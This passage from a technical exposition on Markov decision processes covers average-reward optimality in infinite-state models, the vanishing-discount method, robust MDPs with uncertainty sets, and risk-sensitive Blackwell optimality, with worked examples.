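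A small change to the model makes a gain of 1 achievable, but not by a stationary deterministic policy. Suppose stopping lasts only one step, after which the decision-maker can choose again. A policy that stays n steps in each state n before moving on has a gain of 1, because the rewards approach 1 and moves become rare. Every stationary deterministic policy still either stays in some state n forever, with a gain of n/(n+1), or keeps moving and earns nothing. A stationary policy that randomises can reach 1, for example by staying in state n with probability n/(n+1) at each step and moving on otherwise.

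### The vanishing-discount method

Discounted problems have optimal stationary policies under weaker conditions than average-reward problems, as *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016) points out. Proofs for the average criterion therefore usually use the vanishing-discount method, which starts from discount-optimal policies and lets γ go to 1. This method requires conditions that rule out behaviour like that of the policy that always moves on.

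Linn Sennott gave such conditions in *Average Cost Optimal Stationary Policies in Infinite State Markov Decision Processes* (1989). One state must have the best discounted value at every discount factor, and some stationary policy must reach it from any other state at finite expected cost. Cavazos-Cadena (1989), in *Weak Conditions for the Existence of Optimal Stationary Policies*, no longer requires the same best state at every γ. Converted from costs to rewards, his conditions for models with finitely many actions in each state are:

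- No reward is above 0, and for every number r, only finitely many states offer a reward above −r.
- Under at least one stationary policy, all the states form a single recurrent class, the expected return times are finite, and the gain is finite.

A queue in which each waiting customer costs 1 per step meets the conditions if some policy keeps the average queue length finite and visits every state, even if other policies let the queue grow forever. Earlier conditions typically excluded such models because they required all states to form one recurrent class under every stationary policy.

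The proof follows the discount-optimal policies as γ goes to 1. Call the policy in the second condition the reference policy.

1. For γ close to 1, some state z has the highest discounted value V(z), and z lies in a finite set that does not depend on γ. Outside this set, every step costs more than the long-run average cost of the reference policy, so no state there can be the best.
2. Let h_γ(s) = V(s) − V(z), which is at most 0. Subtracting V(z) from the discounted optimality equation gives (1−γ)V(z) + h_γ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h_γ(s′) }.
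3. From s, the decision-maker could follow the reference policy until the process reaches z, and then switch to the discount-optimal policy. The expected cost of the trip is finite, and h_γ(s) can't be further below 0 than this cost, whatever γ is.
4. All these numbers are bounded in each state, so there is a sequence of discount factors going to 1 along which (1−γ)V(z), h_γ(s) and the chosen action in each state all converge. The limits g and h satisfy g + h(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′), where a is the limiting action in s.
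5. Adding up this inequality over T steps shows that the limiting policy earns at least Tg + h(s) minus the expected value of h after T steps. Since h is never positive, the total is at least Tg + h(s), and the gain is at least g. No policy has a gain above g, because (1−γ) times the optimal discounted value tends to g and, in the limit, is at least as high as any policy's gain.

Step 1 fails in the stopping example because later states always have higher values, so there is no best state. Step 5 also fails because the relative value h(n) = n has no upper limit.

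Step 4 gives an inequality instead of an equation because an action can lead to infinitely many next states. Part of the expected relative value can then come from states further and further away and disappear in the limit. Cavazos-Cadena obtains the equation by also assuming that, after every action, the expected cost of travelling to some fixed state is finite. *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* (Yu, 2019) cites a later counterexample of his in which the inequality has a solution but the equation does not.

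The method also works for continuous states, such as the level of a reservoir. *Existence of Average Optimal Policies in Markov Control Processes* (Hernández-Lerma, 1993) proves that optimal policies exist under mild assumptions if costs grow without bound outside compact sets. *Conditions for Average Optimality in Markov Control Processes with Unbounded Costs* (Montes-de-Oca and Hernández-Lerma, 1994) shows which variants of the vanishing-discount conditions imply which others. *Discrete-time controlled Markov processes with average cost criterion* (Arapostathis, Borkar and colleagues, 1993) surveys three decades of this research.

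These results don't cover infinite models in which irreversible choices make the optimal gain depend on the starting state. According to *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012), every sufficient condition known at the time made the optimal gain the same from every state.

### Bias and overtaking optimality with infinitely many states

A gain-optimal policy in an infinite model can waste reward at the start, just as in a finite one. Bias optimality can't always correct this, because the bias may be infinite. Suppose that state 0 earns 1 and is followed by a wait of random length that earns 0, after which the process returns to state 0. If a full cycle takes m steps on average, the gain is 1/m. If the waiting time has a finite mean but an infinite variance, the expected total reward over T steps from state 0 exceeds T/m by an amount that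 grows without limit as T increases, because the expected wait remaining at time T also grows without limit. The bias is then infinite from every state and can't rank two such policies.

The problem disappears if rewards are bounded and, under every stationary policy, the process approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate. The bias h is then finite, and the expected bias after T steps tends to 0, so the expected total reward over T steps is Tg + h plus an error that vanishes as T grows. A bias-optimal policy's lead over any other stationary policy therefore either grows without limit or tends to the difference in bias, which is never negative. This property, called overtaking optimality, is stronger than the average-overtaking optimality of finite models because it concerns the totals themselves rather than their running averages. Onésimo Hernández-Lerma and Oscar Vega-Amaya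 study criteria ranging from average to overtaking optimality for general state spaces in *Infinite-horizon Markov control processes with undiscounted cost criteria*.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

Decision-makers often know the transition probabilities only approximately. A robust Markov decision process replaces them with an uncertainty set of all the probabilities considered plausible, and scores each policy by its worst case over the set, as if an opponent chose the probabilities. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that the outcome depends on whether the opponent can choose probabilities separately for each action.

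| Uncertainty set | Gain-optimal policy | Blackwell-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each action, with a simple description | stationary and deterministic | stationary and deterministic |
| Separate for each action, any compact set | stationary and deterministic | may not exist |
| Shared by all actions in a state | may not exist, or may have to change over time | may not exist |

With separate sets, some stationary deterministic policy has the best worst-case gain, even among policies that use the whole history. For γ close enough to 1, every stationary deterministic policy that is discount-optimal in the worst case is also gain-optimal. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) proved this for unichain models, and Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the unichain condition is unnecessary. Their proof gives no bound on how close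 to 1 γ must be.

One difference is that there may be no worst set of probabilities for the gain. Suppose that the starting state earns 0 and has a single action. The opponent chooses the probability α, from 0 to 1, of leaving this state at each step. Up to α(1−α) of that probability can go to a state that earns −1 forever, and the rest goes to a state that earns 0 forever. For any α above 0, the worst gain is −(1−α), which approaches −1 as α approaches 0. But at α = 0 the process never leaves and the gain is 0, so no choice of probabilities gives a gain of −1.

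In the discounted version, the opponent does have a best choice, α = (√(1−γ) − (1−γ))/γ. This is about 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. The worst-case probabilities therefore converge to those of a model with a gain of 0, although the worst-case gain is −1. As with the decision-maker in the stopping example, the limit of the opponent's best choices is a bad choice.

Grand-Clément and colleagues use a version of this model with two actions to show that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. The boundaries of the two uncertainty sets cross infinitely often near α = 0. As γ goes to 1, the worst-case probabilities for each action move along its boundary towards α = 0, and the better action changes infinitely many times.

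The uncertainty sets that people normally use don't have such boundaries. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a set definable if we can describe it with polynomials and exponentials, possibly after eliminating auxiliary variables. For example, the set of all distributions within a fixed Euclidean distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance of an estimate is definable. A definable function of one variable can't oscillate infinitely often, as sin(1/x) does near 0. Two policies' worst-case value curves therefore meet only finitely often or coincide near γ = 1, so the existence proof for finite models works again and a Blackwell threshold exists too. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an explicit bound on this threshold for sets with finitely many corners, but Grand-Clément and colleagues find the bound too close to 1 to be useful even in very simple models.

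For sets that are not definable, Grand-Clément and colleagues propose a weaker criterion. A policy is ε-Blackwell-optimal if (1−γ) times its worst-case value is within ε of the best for all γ close enough to 1. Some stationary deterministic policy meets this criterion for every ε > 0, but the stationary deterministic policies that do are exactly the gain-optimal ones, so a policy can meet it despite early losses. In the four-state model, where the probabilities are known, even the policy "slow" meets it, because its shortfall of 3 is multiplied by 1−γ, which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

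No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the best worst-case gain, even with separate sets, because the problem is closely related to a long-open problem about two-player games. In *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, Wang and Si (2025) study the optimality equations when the gain is the same from every state.

Iterative methods converge for definable uncertainty sets. One is value iteration with a discount factor that rises with each pass, for example (t+1)/(t+2) in pass t, and with rewards multiplied by 1 minus that factor. Grand-Clément and colleagues tested it and two other methods on 20-state models of machine replacement, forest management and patient care, and on random models. The error after T passes was usually proportional to 1/T. In the patient-care model, the rising-discount method and plain value iteration converged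 more slowly, with errors roughly proportional to 1/√T.

### Uncertainty shared between actions

If the uncertainty set ties the actions in a state together, the opponent must choose one set of probabilities for all of them and can't respond to the action actually taken. The decision-maker may then gain by randomising. In one example, the opponent fixes a number p between 0 and 1 for the starting state, which earns 0. The decision-maker has two actions:

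- Gamble leads with probability p to a state that earns 1 forever, and otherwise to a state that earns 0 forever.
- Wait leads with probability 1−p to the state that earns 1 forever, and otherwise the process stays where it is.

A policy that gambles with a small probability ε at each step has a gain of at least 1−ε, whatever p is. A policy that never gambles has a gain of 0 if p = 1, because the process never moves. A policy that might gamble at some step has a gain below 1 whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Policies can therefore have a worst-case gain arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1.

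In other models a gain-optimal policy exists but has to change over time. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt the Big Match, a game that Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson analysed in 1968. The opponent again fixes a probability p in advance. At each step the decision-maker either continues, earning 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or ends the game. Ending it yields 1 per step forever with probability 1−p, and 0 forever otherwise.

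Every stationary policy has a worst-case gain of 0, because one that never ends the game has a gain of 0 if p = 0, and one with any chance of ending it eventually does so and has a gain of 0 if p = 1. A better policy tosses a fair coin at the first step, ends the game on heads, and otherwise continues forever. Its gain is (1−p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p, which is the best possible worst-case gain. The discount-optimal policy is stationary and ends the game with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) at each step, so its worst-case gain is 0 however close γ is to 1.

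Another example has a gain-optimal stationary policy but no Blackwell-optimal policy. The decision-maker chooses once between two actions, and for γ of at least 1/2 the only discount-optimal policy picks one of them with probability 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. Because this probability keeps changing as γ goes to 1, no single policy is optimal for all γ close to 1. This happens even though the uncertainty set is simple, an interval of values for p.

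### Aversion to risk

A risk-averse decision-maker may prefer a lower expected reward that varies less. A common way to model this is to replace the expected value of a total reward S by

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)]

where a negative θ means aversion to risk and a positive θ means a taste for it. When θ is close to 0, the score is approximately the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. For example, a coin toss for 8 or nothing has a mean of 4, but counts as only 0.69 at θ = −1. The risk-sensitive gain is the long-run limit of this score for T steps, divided by T.

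Discounting changes the decision-maker's attitude to risk over time. Multiplying a gamble by c multiplies its score by c and changes the risk parameter in that score from θ to θc. Rewards after step t carry a factor of γᵗ, so at that step the decision-maker behaves as if the risk parameter were θγᵗ, which approaches 0 as t grows. A discount-optimal policy may therefore be cautious at first and bolder later. The switch can happen at any step, so there are infinitely many such policies, and the existence proof for Blackwell-optimal policies no longer applies.

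Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control*, adapt an example that shows the effect. In the simplest version of the example, the decision-maker faces the same choice every two steps. The bold action gives a 50 per cent chance of earning 8 at the next step. The cautious action earns 1 immediately and gives a 10 per cent chance of earning 8 at the next step. Without discounting, the bold action is worth 4 per round to a risk-neutral decision-maker and the cautious one 1.8. At θ = −1, the bold action is worth 0.69 and the cautious one 1.11. A risk-averse decision-maker switches to the cautious action when θ falls below about −0.58.

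With θ = −1, a discounting decision-maker is cautious until γᵗ falls below about 0.58 and bold afterwards. The switch comes after about 55 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 550 at γ = 0.999. Since the switching time depends on γ, no single policy is discount-optimal for every γ near 1.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that a modified Blackwell property still holds. For every step n there is a discount factor γₙ below 1 such that, if γ is above γₙ, the rule that the discount-optimal policy uses at step n is optimal for the risk-sensitive gain when used at every step. In the example, the rule at step 100 is the cautious one if γ is above about 0.9946. At γ = 0.99 it is already the bold one, which is wrong for the long run. A programmer should therefore take the rule from an early step of the discounted solution, not the rule it finally settles on.

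*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* stresses that these are two different limits. The late rule corresponds to fixing γ and letting the effective risk parameter go to 0, and the early rule corresponds to fixing θ and letting γ go to 1. In the example, the two rules agree if θ is −0.5, since the bold action is then best in both cases.

The modified property requires finitely many states and strong mixing. It is sufficient that every action gives every next state a positive probability. Both published versions of the example add small probabilities to make the process mix, but only the later version meets this condition. The unichain property may not be enough. Suppose state X earns −1 per step, and the process moves from X to state Y with probability 1/2 at each step, then stays there and earns 0. The ordinary gain is 0 from both states. But at θ = −1, a stay of T steps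 in X has probability 2⁻ᵀ and enters the expectation with weight eᵀ, which grows faster than 2ᵀ. The risk-sensitive gain from X is therefore ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31, although X is transient.

Even slight risk aversion can break ties between gain-optimal policies. In another example by Bäuerle and colleagues, the decision-maker chooses a probability p from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then earns 1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. All three choices have a gain of 0. Only p = 0.1 is optimal when θ is negative and only p = 0.3 when θ is positive, so p = 0.2 is optimal only at θ = 0. If the risk-neutral problem has a unique optimal stationary policy, that policy remains optimal for all θ close enough to 0.
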